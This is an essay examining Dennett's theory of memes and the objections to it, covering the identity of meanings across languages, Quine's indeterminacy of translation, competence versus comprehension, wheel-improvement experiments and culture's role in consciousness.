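In *Comment on "Thinking about Semantic Information"* (2020), Dennett supported these claims with a story. One evening several thousand years ago, a wagon with spoked wheels rolls through a small town in Asia Minor where nobody has ever seen such wheels. It is gone by morning, and the only witnesses are a dog, a donkey, a slightly drunk fisherman and a clever boy of thirteen. Light from the wheels reaches all their eyes, and Dennett allows that their nervous systems encode it in measurable ways, but only the boy gets the idea. He thinks about it, makes sketches and eventually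 builds a wheel, and the town becomes the local source of spoked wheels.

The story is meant to prove that no measurement of the signal would explain the spread of the wheel. The spread depended on what the boy already knew and could do. The story also shows that counting the creatures exposed to a meme is not enough to count its copies.

Dennett used a different story to argue that people can share information without sharing a code. Jacques shoots his uncle dead in Trafalgar Square, and Sherlock arrests him. Tom reads about it in *The Guardian*, and Boris in *Pravda*. Dennett held that all four have the information that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, even if none of them has put it to himself in those words. He imagined a quiz show that asks, in English, French and Russian, whether such a murder took place, and said all four would press the "yes" button.

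This is a sensible test, but it shows only that the four agree on one question. They might give different answers if the host asked whether the killer was related to the victim. So whether two people have the same information depends partly on how much detail the question requires.

The third thought experiment concerns explanation. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) imagined two boxes joined by a copper wire. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. The first button turns on the red light and the second turns on the green one, with about one failure in a billion. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. They can follow each string through the computer inside box B and explain why a particular light came on. But they cannot find what all the strings that turn on the red light have in common. When they alter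 a string at random, the amber light almost always comes on.

The builders, Al and Bo, then explain how the boxes work. Each box holds a huge store of facts about the world, but the two boxes use different internal codes. The first button makes box A transmit a true English sentence, and the second makes it transmit a false one. Box B translates the sentence into its own code and checks it against its own facts. It turns on the red light if the sentence is true, the green light if it is false, and the amber light if what it receives is not an English sentence.

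Dennett concluded that nobody could usefully explain the pattern without referring to what the strings mean. In a postscript he granted that there must be a description of the red strings purely in terms of their bits, but thought it would be "utterly inscrutable". Someone who knows the secret can produce a new red string immediately, for example by typing that whales don't fly.

This supports classifying memes by meaning, because it shows how items with no common form can reliably have the same effect. It does not show that only one account of their meaning is correct. In the fable, some philosophers object that the red strings are not exactly the true ones, since Al and Bo included a few mistakes. Others find fault with every alternative definition.

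Yet the scientists could have counted the red strings before anyone defined them, because box B had already sorted them. People likewise recognise a joke they have heard before, and retell it or not, even when no scientist is studying them. The evolution of memes therefore depends on people who interpret them, but those people are part of the process, not outside observers. They sort less consistently than box B, as Rathkopf's example of fashion showed.

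### Codes, measures and readers

Miłkowski (2020), in *Thinking about Semantic Information*, objected that the Trafalgar Square story shows only that the same information can have different codes, not that it can exist without one, as Dennett wanted to prove. Tom has to recognise Latin letters and Boris Cyrillic ones, and each has to combine them into words and sentences, all through physical processes in the brain. Miłkowski argued that any information must have some physical form, and that researchers can measure it, for instance by counting the yes-or-no questions needed to describe that form completely.

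Dennett replied that he had never denied that brains use codes, or that a theory of the mind has to measure them. He denied that this makes the content itself coded or measurable. Suppose Brazil has played France in the World Cup final, and someone walks into a bar and says "No samba tonight!" The listener learns that Brazil has lost, though the two had not agreed on a code beforehand. Waving a baguette in triumph would have conveyed the same news, and so would thousands of other signals. Dennett thought that calling each of them a code would multiply codes unnecessarily.

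Miłkowski is right about the logic, because four people can each use a code without sharing one, and a waved baguette is still a physical signal. But Dennett is right that measuring a signal does not measure what someone learns from it, since the baguette can convey the same result as a long match report. In *A Difference That Makes a Difference*, Dennett said he stood by the book's chapter on information but that it was "under revision", following his work with the evolutionary biologist David Haig.

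The theory of memes does not depend on settling this dispute. To find out whether an idea is spreading, researchers have to count its copies, not measure how much information each one contains. Miłkowski's measure would not help them decide whether two different messages express the same idea.

Rathkopf raised another difficulty in *Mental Evolution*, arguing that semantic information exists only if some mechanism can use it. He accepted that language can convey more than it encodes. A person who texts a friend that the subway is delayed also lets her know that he will be late, because she can work it out. Dennett had claimed that DNA does something similar. Birds that have never seen a nest can build one typical of their species, and Dennett held that their DNA gives clues about how to do this without literally encoding it. Rathkopf asked what reads the clues. The DNA has its effect through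 the cell, the growing body and the surroundings, and he doubted that these together respond to particular genes specifically enough to count as a reader.

Haig and Dennett (2017), in *Haig's 'strange inversion of reasoning' (Dennett) and Making sense*, define such a reader, or interpreter, as "a mechanism that uses information in choice". Even a simple device can meet this definition, but that does not show that a developing bird contains an interpreter, so Rathkopf's doubt about nests remains. His objection is much weaker against memes, since culture has plenty of readers. It does mean that a book in a language nobody can read contains an idea only in the sense that someone might one day recover it.

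### Three pairs of words

Grabarczyk also objected to Dennett's argument from the existence of words to the existence of memes, because the existence of words is obvious only for sounds and written marks. Dennett described children learning sounds together with their meanings, but had not explained how people copy a meaning. Grabarczyk therefore accused him of smuggling meaning into the theory. He added that Dennett had given no identity conditions, which are rules for deciding when two things count as the same. He illustrated the problem by asking which of three pairs of words are copies of one meme.

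| Pair | Form | Meaning | Common ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish "idea" and English "idea" | Same spelling, slightly different pronunciation | Same | Yes, in Greek |
| Polish "aktualnie" and English "actually" | Similar | Different: "aktualnie" means "currently" | Yes, in Latin |
| English "son" and Ancient Greek "hyós" | Different | Same | Yes, in Proto-Indo-European |

Every pair has a common ancestor, so descent alone does not distinguish them. If copies of the same meme must also share a meaning, the first and third pairs qualify. If they must sound similar, the first and second do. Grabarczyk also described some British friends who saw "kurczaki", the Polish word for chickens, on a shop window in Poland. They found the word funny and began to use it for anything bizarre. They had copied the sound without the meaning, and he asked whether this was an old meme or a new one.

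In his 2020 reply, Dennett admitted that the book's treatment of meaning had been "rather perfunctory" and outlined a fuller one. On this account, the meaning of a word or brain state depends on its role in the whole life of the organism that uses it, including what the organism would do in other circumstances, what it needs to survive, and its evolutionary ancestry. The word or brain state does not have its meaning by itself, or through its relations to other words alone. Dennett called such properties "super-relational".

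He also compared meanings to species, following the philosopher Mark Richard. A word's meaning shifts gradually but stays stable enough for most purposes, because speakers take much the same things for granted when they interpret one another. He took from Ruth Millikan the idea that people do not need to share identical concepts. Each person has what Millikan calls a unicept, a private way of keeping track of cats, houses or democracy. People keep their unicepts roughly aligned by talking to one another and dealing with the same world. Dennett concluded that philosophers can stop looking for exact conditions that every instance of a concept must meet.

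This gives him a reasonable description of each case. The two words spelled "idea" belong to a lineage that has hardly diverged. "Aktualnie" and "actually" have diverged in meaning, as species diverge after their populations separate. "Son" and "hyós" have kept their meaning while their sounds changed. The joke about "kurczaki" is a new branch that kept only the sound. A biologist could describe a family of animals in the same way without first defining "the same animal".

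But the reply implies that people never copy a word's full meaning. If that meaning depends on the word's role in a whole life, no two people mean exactly the same thing by it, because no two people have lived the same life. The quiz show example suggests that they may copy just enough of the meaning to produce the same answer or action in a particular kind of situation. Two copies are then the same meme only for some purpose, and anyone who claims that a meme is spreading has to say what that purpose is.

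### When vague boundaries matter

Biologists manage without sharp boundaries between species, and Dennett thought people who study culture could do the same with meanings. Whether they can depends on how borderline cases affect their counts. Suppose researchers survey a town twice to see whether Darwin's idea of natural selection is spreading. Some people explain it correctly. Others give a garbled version, in which animals change because they try to, and it is unclear whether they have the same idea. A strict count excludes these borderline cases, and a broad count includes them.

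| Town | First survey | Second survey | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few borderline cases | 1,000 clear, 50 borderline | 1,300 clear, 80 borderline | Up 30% | Up 31% |
| Many borderline cases | 1,000 clear, 600 borderline | 1,100 clear, 300 borderline | Up 10% | Down 12.5% |

In the first town, the vagueness is harmless because the idea is spreading no matter where the researchers draw the line. In the second, whether it is spreading depends on which versions they count. Conservationists have the same problem counting Scottish wildcats, which interbreed with domestic cats, because the total depends on how much domestic ancestry a wildcat may have. Both the conservationists and the researchers in the second town can solve the problem by stating their standard.

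The comparison with species therefore works for ideas that people can state fairly precisely, but it works badly for some of the memes Dennett discussed most, such as faith, tolerance and education. People use each of these words for a wide range of attitudes and practices, so borderline cases may well outnumber clear ones. The claim that tolerance is a better replicator than some rival idea has no definite meaning until someone specifies a version of tolerance.

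### Indeterminate meanings

A vague idea has clear cases and unclear ones, but Dennett thought that even a clear case could have two equally good interpretations, as with Ella's beliefs. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he gave another example, a story he had heard about Siamese speakers who had a word for cats, which he called "kat", but had only ever seen Siamese cats. When they first saw other breeds, they had to decide whether these were kats too. If nothing in their earlier use of "kat" settled the question, he argued, there was no fact about whether it had meant cats in general or only Siamese cats.

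This kind of indeterminacy does not affect the count. Before the other breeds arrived, both interpretations applied to the same speakers using the same word for the same animals. If some speakers later extend the word and others refuse to, researchers can count the two groups separately. Only the question of which later meaning the earlier speakers had in mind has no answer. Similarly, when one species splits into two, there may be no fact about which of them the ancestors belonged to.

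Dennett thought that such indeterminacy was necessary for meanings to evolve. He imagined frogs in a zoo whose keepers feed them pellets instead of flies. The frogs' eyes respond to small dark moving things, so the frogs snap at the pellets and thrive. Those that detect pellets best leave the most offspring, and after enough generations the signal from the eye has the function of detecting pellets. There is no exact moment at which it stops meaning "fly". If the frogs' eyes had responded only to flies, selection could not have given the signal its new function.

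The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had made a much more sweeping claim, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. A linguist studying an unknown language notices that people say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit-part" (a piece of a rabbit still attached to the rest) fits the same occasions, because one is present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour the whole rabbit. But the word translated as "the same" might mean "part of the same rabbit", in which case "yes" fits both translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which one is correct.

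Quine also argued that two translators could attribute different theories of the world to the same speaker, each consistent with everything the speaker would ever say or do. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely determines a scientific theory either, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation has an extra problem. Adopting a theory of nature settles what there is in the world, but even a complete theory would leave the choice between translations open. Other critics reply that people know what they mean, which would be impossible if there were no fact about it.

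Dennett accepted some version of Quine's view. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan points out that Dennett sometimes wrote that there may be no deeper facts to settle which interpretation is correct, and sometimes that there are none.

The rabbit example does not threaten the theory of memes, because the rival translation renames the meme without changing which items are copies of it. If 400 of 1,000 villagers believe that a gavagai brings luck, their belief is about rabbits on one translation and about rabbit parts on the other. Either way, the same 400 people hold it, they learned it from the same neighbours, and it spreads at the same rate.

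Quine's second argument is a bigger problem when we count copies of a meme across languages. Suppose that a foreign doctor teaches villagers that germs cause disease, and two translators later disagree about whether the villagers believe the germ theory or a theory about spirits too small to see. If nothing could settle their disagreement, there would be no fact about whether the germ theory had reached the village. The villagers plainly learned their theory from the doctor, but that would not make it the same meme, because Dennett requires a common meaning as well as a common ancestor.

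Dennett could say, as he did about crosswords, that two equally good complete translations would be extraordinarily hard to find. The translators could also ask the villagers why boiling water makes it safer to drink, and whether an offering would work just as well. Their answers would probably favour one translation over the other. That is enough for practical purposes, but it would not satisfy someone who accepts all of Quine's argument.

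Millikan thinks the problem is smaller than Quine supposed. On her view, history determines what a belief is about, just as it determines what a thing is for. That history is sometimes ambiguous, but only on particular points, and poor evidence about the past does not make the past indeterminate. Dennett came close to her position when he discussed the frogs. He decided what the signal meant by considering the environment in which their eyes had evolved, and held that where this gave no answer, there was none to find.

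## Who selects the ideas: copying, understanding and the self

Researchers who can count the copies of an idea still have to explain why people take up some ideas and not others. One answer is that people choose. A student reads two theories, finds one more convincing, and later teaches it to her own students. Dennett thought that earlier memes had also shaped the student's mind, including her sense of what makes a theory convincing. His account therefore looks circular, because memes make the minds that select them.

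Dawkins had kept the mind separate from its memes by supposing a "we" who can rebel against them, but Dennett called this independent mind "a myth". He thought the most striking differences in what people can do come from the memes they have taken in, and that this is why literate minds differ from illiterate ones. He also thought people could not escape their memes by siding with their genes, and considered it foolish to try.

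The circle is not a problem if its steps happen at different times. A girl who learns to read at six uses that skill at twenty to decide which books to recommend. Reading helped form the mind that now selects the books, but reading did not have to select itself. The process could also start without earlier memes, because the first ones could appeal to preferences people had inherited genetically, such as a liking for sweet things.

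Much of the selecting also happens before an idea reaches a person. Minds have room for only so many ideas, so people rely on what Dennett called filters, such as a rule to ignore everything in a certain newspaper. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, suggested that poets could earn a living by putting their poems on a computer network, where anyone could read one for a penny. Dennett replied that no lover of poetry would search through thousands of files of bad verse, and that readers would pay editors to do it and critics to compare the editors. Editing and criticism are memes too, and they do not always preserve the best work. Dennett suspected that philosophers often help a weak article survive because their first-year students can refute it.

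### A self made of stories

If there is no independent mind, it is unclear who is choosing when the student chooses a theory. Dennett answered this in "The Self as the Center of Narrative Gravity", first published in 1988 as "Why we are all novelists". He thought the self was a useful abstraction, like an object's centre of gravity. People constantly tell stories about what they did and why, and other people tell stories about them. The self is the character all these stories are about. Nobody will find it in the brain, and some questions about it may have no answer, just as there is no fact about what a character in a novel ate on a day the novel leaves out.

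In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett described the self in terms of memes. Mason, in *Thoughts as Tools*, quotes his view that people are who they are because of "the coalitions of memes that govern" their decisions over the long run. Mason concludes that nobody needs to fear being ruled by memes, because people are their memes and so are in charge if their memes are.

Mason's conclusion is too hasty, because people do not identify with all their memes. Dennett had little control over the tune when he caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango". In 1998 he asked why people take more pride in their ideas than in their other daily products, such as faeces. He answered that they identify with some of their memes, and that other memes encourage them to do so. Mason's conclusion therefore holds for the memes in the governing coalition, but not for a tune that someone would like to forget.

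Dennett calls the self a centre of narrative gravity. A centre of gravity exerts no force, so this self cannot select the student's theory, and the habits and standards in her brain do that instead. But describing her as someone who cares about evidence is a short way to predict what those habits and standards will lead her to accept, so the self is a real pattern in the same sense as a belief.

### Standards that people learn from others

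Dennett counted the concepts of truth, goodness, beauty and obligation among the most firmly established memes. This seems to undermine his own theory. If people accept a standard of truth because it spread well, they may have no reason to trust it or a theory that meets it. Dennett did little to ease this suspicion. He told an audience in 1989 that he was trying to create "robust, aggressive copies" of his ideas in their minds, and he conceded that the idea of memes might spread even if it was a bad one.

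An idea's popularity is evidence of its truth only if true ideas catch on more often than false ones. Suppose people meet 100 true ideas and 100 false ones, and 60 of the true ideas catch on but only 20 of the false ones. Then 60 of the 80 ideas that catch on, or 75%, are true. If 40 of each had caught on, only half would be true, and popularity would not be evidence of truth.

Dennett argues that people could not have survived if they had chosen their ideas no better than chance. This is of limited help here, because an idea can be helpful without being true. For example, a story about a monster in the river may keep children from drowning. The argument therefore supports beliefs about which berries are safe more strongly than it supports a philosophical theory, because survival does not depend on being right about memes.

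A better defence is that people can check an idea wherever it came from. Someone who learned arithmetic from a teacher can still recheck a bill and find a mistake. Readers can likewise test the theory of memes against evidence, using standards of evidence that they learned from others. The theory would refute itself only if it implied that those standards mislead people. It does not imply this, but it does not show that the standards are good either. When Dennett asked by what "eternal ideal" people should judge memes, he answered only that norms such as truth help to make people what they are. That explains why people can hardly give up these norms, but it is not a reason to think them correct.

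One of Dennett's examples needed such a check. In the lecture he quoted a letter in which Mozart says he has no idea where his musical thoughts come from. The philosopher Peter Kivy then told him that the letter was a fake. Dennett kept the quotation in the published text because it suited him so well, and he took its survival as an illustration of how memes outgrow their authors. But he reported Kivy's correction in a note, because "Historical accuracy is important".

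### Snowmobiles, horses and pigeons

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that describing culture as evolving left out the part that most needs explaining. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he argued that the ingenuity, beauty and truth of cultural products come from the thinking of people, who invent new versions on purpose and understand what they take over from others. He thought that calling this Lamarckian evolution amounted to confessing "that one has no idea how it works".

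Dennett replied that Pinker should have used animal breeding as his comparison. Breeders deliberately gave pigeons fancy plumage, dachshunds short legs and Holstein cows huge udders. Darwin contrasted such artificial selection with natural selection, which has no foresight, and Dennett thought many readers had wrongly concluded that the two exclude each other. A dachshund inherits its features by the same laws as an eagle, but its ancestors' environment included people who strongly preferred short legs. Dennett also found it ironic that Pinker, an expert on language, raised this objection, since languages are well designed even though almost certainly nobody designed them.

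He applied the same reasoning to the Cree of northern Canada, who had taken up snowmobiles. James Boone and Eric Smith had pointed out that owners having more children did not explain why snowmobiles spread. The idea of the snowmobile may have spread more effectively than the idea of the snowshoe, but they denied that this would be natural selection, because it depends on people deciding what works best. Dennett agreed that people had decided, but denied that this ruled out selection. Domesticated horses multiplied quickly after they reached Native Americans, and their numbers fell sharply once there were cars. These were changes in the horses' fitness, even though human decisions caused them.

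This shows that choice and selection are compatible, but not that talk of selection helps explain the snowmobile's spread. If hunters could see that it was faster, an economist could explain its spread from that alone. In Cognition and Culture's *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, Godfrey-Smith insists that a theory of memes should really differ from the traditional picture of people making rational choices. He expects talk of memes to survive mainly as an informal summary of cultural changes that people barely understand. The spread of snowmobiles does not seem to be such a change.

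Pinker's point about invention also stands. A breeder waits for useful variants to appear and keeps them, whereas an engineer works out in advance what a machine will need. Artificial selection is therefore a good model of how people choose among existing designs, but not of how they think of new ones. To answer Pinker fully, Dennett also had to claim that people invent by generating many possibilities and discarding most of them. Dennett (2018) made a claim of this kind in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, writing that any account of intelligence that does not beg the question has to include something like natural selection.

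### From blind change to deliberate design

Pinker and Dennett were also thinking of different parts of culture. In his 2013 talk *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, Dennett described culture as a process that began very Darwinian and has become less so, a change he called "de-Darwinizing". The first speakers could do more once they had words, and much later people came to value, trade and design parts of their culture.

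*From Bacteria to Bach and Back* presents the idea as a cube, a diagram format Dennett took from Godfrey-Smith. According to *Mental Evolution*, its three axes measure how well people understand the changes in their culture, how far they find new versions by directed search rather than by chance, and how far someone controls the change from the top down. Rathkopf's examples show how a change can be high on one axis and low on another.

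| Case | Understanding | Search | Control from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift in pronunciation | Low, since speakers often do not notice it | Chance | Low, since speakers simply imitate one another |
| David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of brain cells that respond to lines | High | Largely chance, since it depended on a crack in a glass slide | High |
| An imagined firm's discovery, by machine learning, that a cancer drug prevents dementia | Low, since nobody knows how the drug does it | Exhaustive search of the data | High |
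| A proof in number theory | High | Efficient search | High |

The shift in pronunciation and the proof belong at opposite corners of the cube, and the two discoveries lie between them. In his talk, Dennett put early culture in the same corner as the shift in pronunciation, and Alan Turing, Antoni Gaudí, Albert Einstein and Pablo Picasso in the opposite corner. Turing had to produce drawings before anyone would pay for his computer at Manchester, whereas termites build without any plan. Picasso said that he did not search but found. Dennett called this "a brilliant brag" and said it was true of nobody. He thought most of life takes place in the middle of the cube, as when a chess player makes a lucky move, realises only later how good it was, and explains it as if he had known all along.

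The cube is consistent with Dennett's reply to Pinker only if natural selection in the broad sense includes deliberate choice and the cube measures how blind the process is. The broad claim is then true of a proof in number theory, but it explains almost nothing about how a mathematician found the proof.

Rathkopf accepts that reasoning gradually replaces natural selection. He compares the remaining memes to the ingredients of a cake, which nobody can pick out after baking, although it may be useful to know what they were. His example is histories that credit good ideas to a few gifted people and leave out the earlier mistakes and failed searches.

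### From competence to comprehension

Culture can become less Darwinian only if some people understand what they are doing, so Dennett had to explain where their understanding came from. Rathkopf uses gull chicks to illustrate competence without comprehension. The chicks look clever when they pester their mothers for food, but Niko Tinbergen showed that they respond to almost anything about the size and shape of a beak.

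Dennett thought children start learning words in much the same way. He cited Deb Roy, who recorded his own son learning to talk and found that the boy had heard a word only about five times, on average, before he tried to say it. At first a word is just a sound to a child. Then it becomes a familiar sound that goes with certain situations, and eventually a small habit that the child can use, though not always well.

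Grabarczyk objected that this does not explain how understanding arises. If people can take in memes without understanding them, then taking in more memes gives them more competences, but it is not clear why understanding should ever result. He also found that Dennett seems to contradict himself in his book, writing that some higher levels of culture "really do depend on comprehension" but also that comprehension is never the source of competence. Yet a student who comes to understand a theory can often solve problems she could not solve before.

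Dennett's own example was translation, which he thought required comprehension, although in 2017 Google Translate did it without any. Language models can now translate a sentence and also explain why they chose a particular word. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations show understanding, but they make it harder to cite machine translation as an example of competence with no sign of comprehension.

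In his 2020 reply, Dennett agreed that nobody could copy certain memes without some comprehension, and said there were thousands of these, which teachers have to explain and students have to work at. He thought that people come to understand things by explaining them, and that understanding makes them better at explaining. A small gain in one makes possible a small gain in the other, so neither has to be fully developed before the other can begin. Words help because they give people something to return to. For example, a man can remind himself that he promised Alf a salmon for the loan of a fishing pole, which Dennett thought no animal or speechless child could do. People can also question themselves about what they know and why they act as they do.

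Learning multiplication might involve such a series. A girl learns to recite that seven eights are fifty-six. Later she uses this to divide 56 by 8. Then she notices that she can also get 56 by adding seven to seven sevens, and finally she explains to a friend why that works. Each step is a further competence, and by the last one most people would say that she understands. If comprehension is made of competences like these, it does not have to arrive at any particular moment. Most of the conflict that Grabarczyk found would then disappear too, because the competences that make up her understanding can produce new competences.

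Memes play little part in the reply, however. Grabarczyk's own explanation is that people had to give one another reasons to cooperate, and that their communities judged whether the reasons were the right ones. He took this account from the philosopher Robert Brandom and remarked that it can be told without mentioning memes. Dennett accepted that giving reasons was important, but thought that evolution had to explain why communities enforce such norms. He called violations of Brandom's norms "naughty" and violations of an engineer's norms "stupid", and considered the engineer's norms more basic. This is an argument for an evolutionary explanation, but not for one in which memes are what evolved.

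Dennett recommended *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, which he called the first detailed study of the skills that people teach one another. He and Rathkopf also discussed it in a commentary, *Mending Wall* (2019). Heyes argues that people learn from others not only what to think but also some of their ways of thinking. Reading is a clear example, because writing is too recent for people to have evolved a special capacity for it, yet practised readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. Heyes extends the argument to imitation and language. If she is right about imitation, people get some of their ability to copy from culture, as well as the things they copy. Dennett's claim that memes make minds would then be easier to test, because children who had less practice at imitating should be worse at it.

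### What does the selecting inside a mind

Kate Distin objected in *The Selfish Meme* (2005) that memes cannot be all there is to a mind, because something other than memes has to select among them. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, raised a similar problem about animals. Dennett had sorted minds into four grades:

- *Darwinian* creatures act on instinct.
- *Skinnerian* creatures learn by trial and error.
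- *Popperian* creatures test an action in an internal model before they try it.
- *Gregorian* creatures, who are all human, also use thinking tools such as words, and can think about their own models.

A Popperian creature imagines actions before it takes them, so it can reject a bad idea instead of dying from it. Clatterbuck asked what selects among the imagined actions. The world cannot do this, because the animal has not yet acted on them, and Dennett did not want to put a little judge inside its head.

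Dennett suggested that feelings select ideas. Some options have a "smell" that attracts or repels an animal before it acts. The extreme case is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill just once after eating a food then avoids it. Experimenters can easily trick such a rat, because it relies on the "smell" and does not understand the danger. Dennett thought that people often do the same, and that many thinkers reject a hypothesis without examining it because it "smacks of teleology". He thought people can learn, with practice, to tolerate such a feeling long enough to test the idea.

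This also answers Distin, partly by agreeing with her. Feelings of attraction and aversion are not memes, and animals had them before memes existed. But these feelings do not amount to Dawkins's independent "we" either, and people often learn from others how to resist them. Distin's objection counts against the view that minds consist entirely of memes, but Dennett claimed in 1989 only that memes create human minds "to a very great degree".

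Clatterbuck's other questions are harder for Dennett. He held that we should not attribute comprehension to an animal if we can explain its behavior without it. He concluded that only humans truly comprehend, and that words are much of the reason. But dogs and bonobos that live among people hear words constantly and have gained far less from them. Words may also be of little use to a creature that comprehends nothing. A child can learn the word "hammer" only if the people around her use it regularly in the same situations. The word helps her more if a carpenter who hears it will mend something rather than hurt her. Both conditions depend on cooperation. Clatterbuck also thought that people may have needed to grasp abstract relations before words could help them much, in which case words did not create this kind of comprehension.

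Dennett replied that cooperation and shared attention could have evolved together with language, starting from simple kinds of imitation that other animals also have. Shared understanding would then be a result of using words rather than a requirement for it. He was much less sure why this had happened only in humans. He wrote that perhaps something in the social life of human ancestors favoured labels for things with many uses, as well as simple signals such as alarm calls. This account describes how language could have evolved but does not show that it evolved that way. Dennett's rule cannot settle the question either, because an animal may understand more than its behaviour requires.

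### The wheel experiment

The claim that useful things can improve without anyone understanding them is easier to test. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested it in Lille with 140 people and a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could be set in 12 positions. The wheel spins more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it starts faster if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the lower end of the track.

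The participants were divided into 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. After their attempts, everyone looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
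|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres an hour | 145.7 metres an hour |
| Correct answers out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The best possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap. Understanding did not improve, and was slightly better than random guessing, which would have scored about 3.3.

In another 14 chains, people also passed on a short written theory. The wheels improved at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about the distance of the weights from the axle understood that factor better than people without a theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. In both cases people mostly tried arrangements that fitted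 the theory, so they had little chance to discover the other factor. This fits Dennett's view that ideas people have already taken in affect what they select later, though here the inherited theories did not make them better at selecting.

The experiment supports competence without comprehension, but it did not test blind evolution. Participants were trying to make the wheel faster and could see the result of each attempt. They tended to put the centre of mass in helpful places rather than choosing arrangements at random. Each person passed on their last two arrangements, good or bad, to a single successor, so no arrangement could spread by being copied by more people. On Dennett's cube, understanding was low but the search was partly directed.

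François Osiurak and colleagues repeated the experiment in Lyon, and this time understanding rose along the chains as the wheels improved. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how they rebuilt the wheel, wrote a longer test of 24 questions without the option to answer "no difference", and added a control group with no experience of the wheel.

The longer test may explain the difference. Ten questions give only a rough measure, and the margin of error in Lille ran from a fall of about 1.4 points over a whole chain to a rise of about 1.0, so Derex and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement.

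*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. In some chains, the experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning aloud. In others, people passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. The results followed the same general trends as in Lille and Lyon. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the experiment records what people do but does not test how they think, so it can reveal little about the evolution of human thought.

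Part of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Osiurak uses "technical reasoning" to mean a non-verbal grasp of how physical objects behave. Dennett could count this as another competence rather than as understanding, since a person may have it without being able to say why a wheel is fast. But it leads people towards good designs, so it leaves less for blind variation and selection to explain. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues contrast their account with the theory that people mostly copied technology blindly and kept whatever worked. If people who reason about a tool tend to change it in the same direction, technology improves partly through the attraction that Claidière and Sperber had described.

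*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works can go on using it as long as nothing changes. If the materials run out or the task is different, they will often need to know why it worked to adapt it. This suggests an answer to Grabarczyk's question of why comprehension appeared. The Lille experiment could not reveal this advantage of comprehension because the wheel and the track stayed the same throughout. An experimenter could test the argument by changing the track halfway along each chain and seeing whether the people who understood how the wheel worked on the old track were quicker to improve it for the new one.

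## Whether culture creates consciousness

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett argued that human consciousness is too recent to be innate. He called it "largely the product of cultural evolution", passed on to each child through early training, and his slogan was that consciousness is a huge complex of memes. This is a much bolder claim than saying that children learn to read, calculate and justify themselves from others, which few people would deny.

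The claim that culture creates consciousness looks false at first sight, because a newborn baby seems to feel hunger and a dog seems to smell its dinner without being taught to. Whether Dennett can answer this objection depends on what he thought memes do to a brain and what he meant by "consciousness".

### A serial machine in a parallel brain

Dennett took the idea of a virtual machine from computing. A laptop can work as a calculator or a typewriter, depending on its program, while its circuits stay the same. The calculator is a virtual machine because it consists of rules the hardware follows, not separate parts. Dennett thought the conscious mind is also a virtual machine, running on a brain that naturally works very differently.

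In a review of *Consciousness Explained*, Sedivy (1995) describes Dennett's theory that many processes run in the brain at once, each fixing some simple content. These contents join into coalitions with more complex contents. The coalitions compete, and no supervisor chooses between them. Yet people seem to think one thing after another, so Dennett had to explain where this order comes from.

Dennett's explanation starts from the problem of recall. To anticipate events, a brain must store useful facts and bring up the right one at the right time. Dennett thought brains do this by stimulating themselves, in effect by asking themselves questions. Other animals can do this a little, and language lets people do it almost constantly.

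Dennett invented a story about how the habit of talking to oneself might have begun. Some early humans ask for help when they are stuck, and answer when others ask. One day one of them asks for help when nobody else is there, hears the question, and answers it. One part of the brain had information that another part needed, but no internal pathway connected them. The spoken question connected them by going out through the mouth and back in through the ears. Later speakers could do the same in a whisper, and eventually in silence.

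Someone who has lost her keys does something similar when she asks herself where she last had them. The question brings back a memory of a café, which prompts her to ask when the café closes. This is how a brain that does many things at once can produce a train of thought. Dennett held that children acquire this way of thinking along with language, as a system of habits that earlier people invented and "debugged". He concluded that anything with such a virtual machine in control "is conscious in the fullest sense".

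The words she uses are memes, since she learned them by copying other people. It is less clear whether her habit of asking herself questions is also a meme. The first person in Dennett's story did not copy it from anyone, and every child who learns to talk might discover it independently. The habit would then be an effect of memes but not itself a meme. Dennett's slogan does not allow for this, but it is compatible with his more careful statement that consciousness is a complex of the effects of memes in brains.

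### Competing drafts and fame in the brain

*Consciousness Explained* contains another account, the Multiple Drafts model. Dennett thought that the brain produces several versions of events in parallel and keeps revising them, like drafts of an article. No version becomes the official one at any exact moment. Many people imagine instead that perceptions become conscious when they reach a particular place in the brain, a place he considered imaginary and called the Cartesian Theater.

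On this model, a content is conscious because of the effects it goes on to have. Dennett later wrote that consciousness is "cerebral celebrity—nothing more and nothing less". The conscious contents are those that hold on to the brain's resources long enough to affect such things as memory and behaviour. *Get Real* compares this to ordinary fame. It makes no sense to say that a man became famous but nobody ever paid him attention, because fame consists in getting attention. Dennett thought it made equally little sense to say that a content became conscious but had no further effects.

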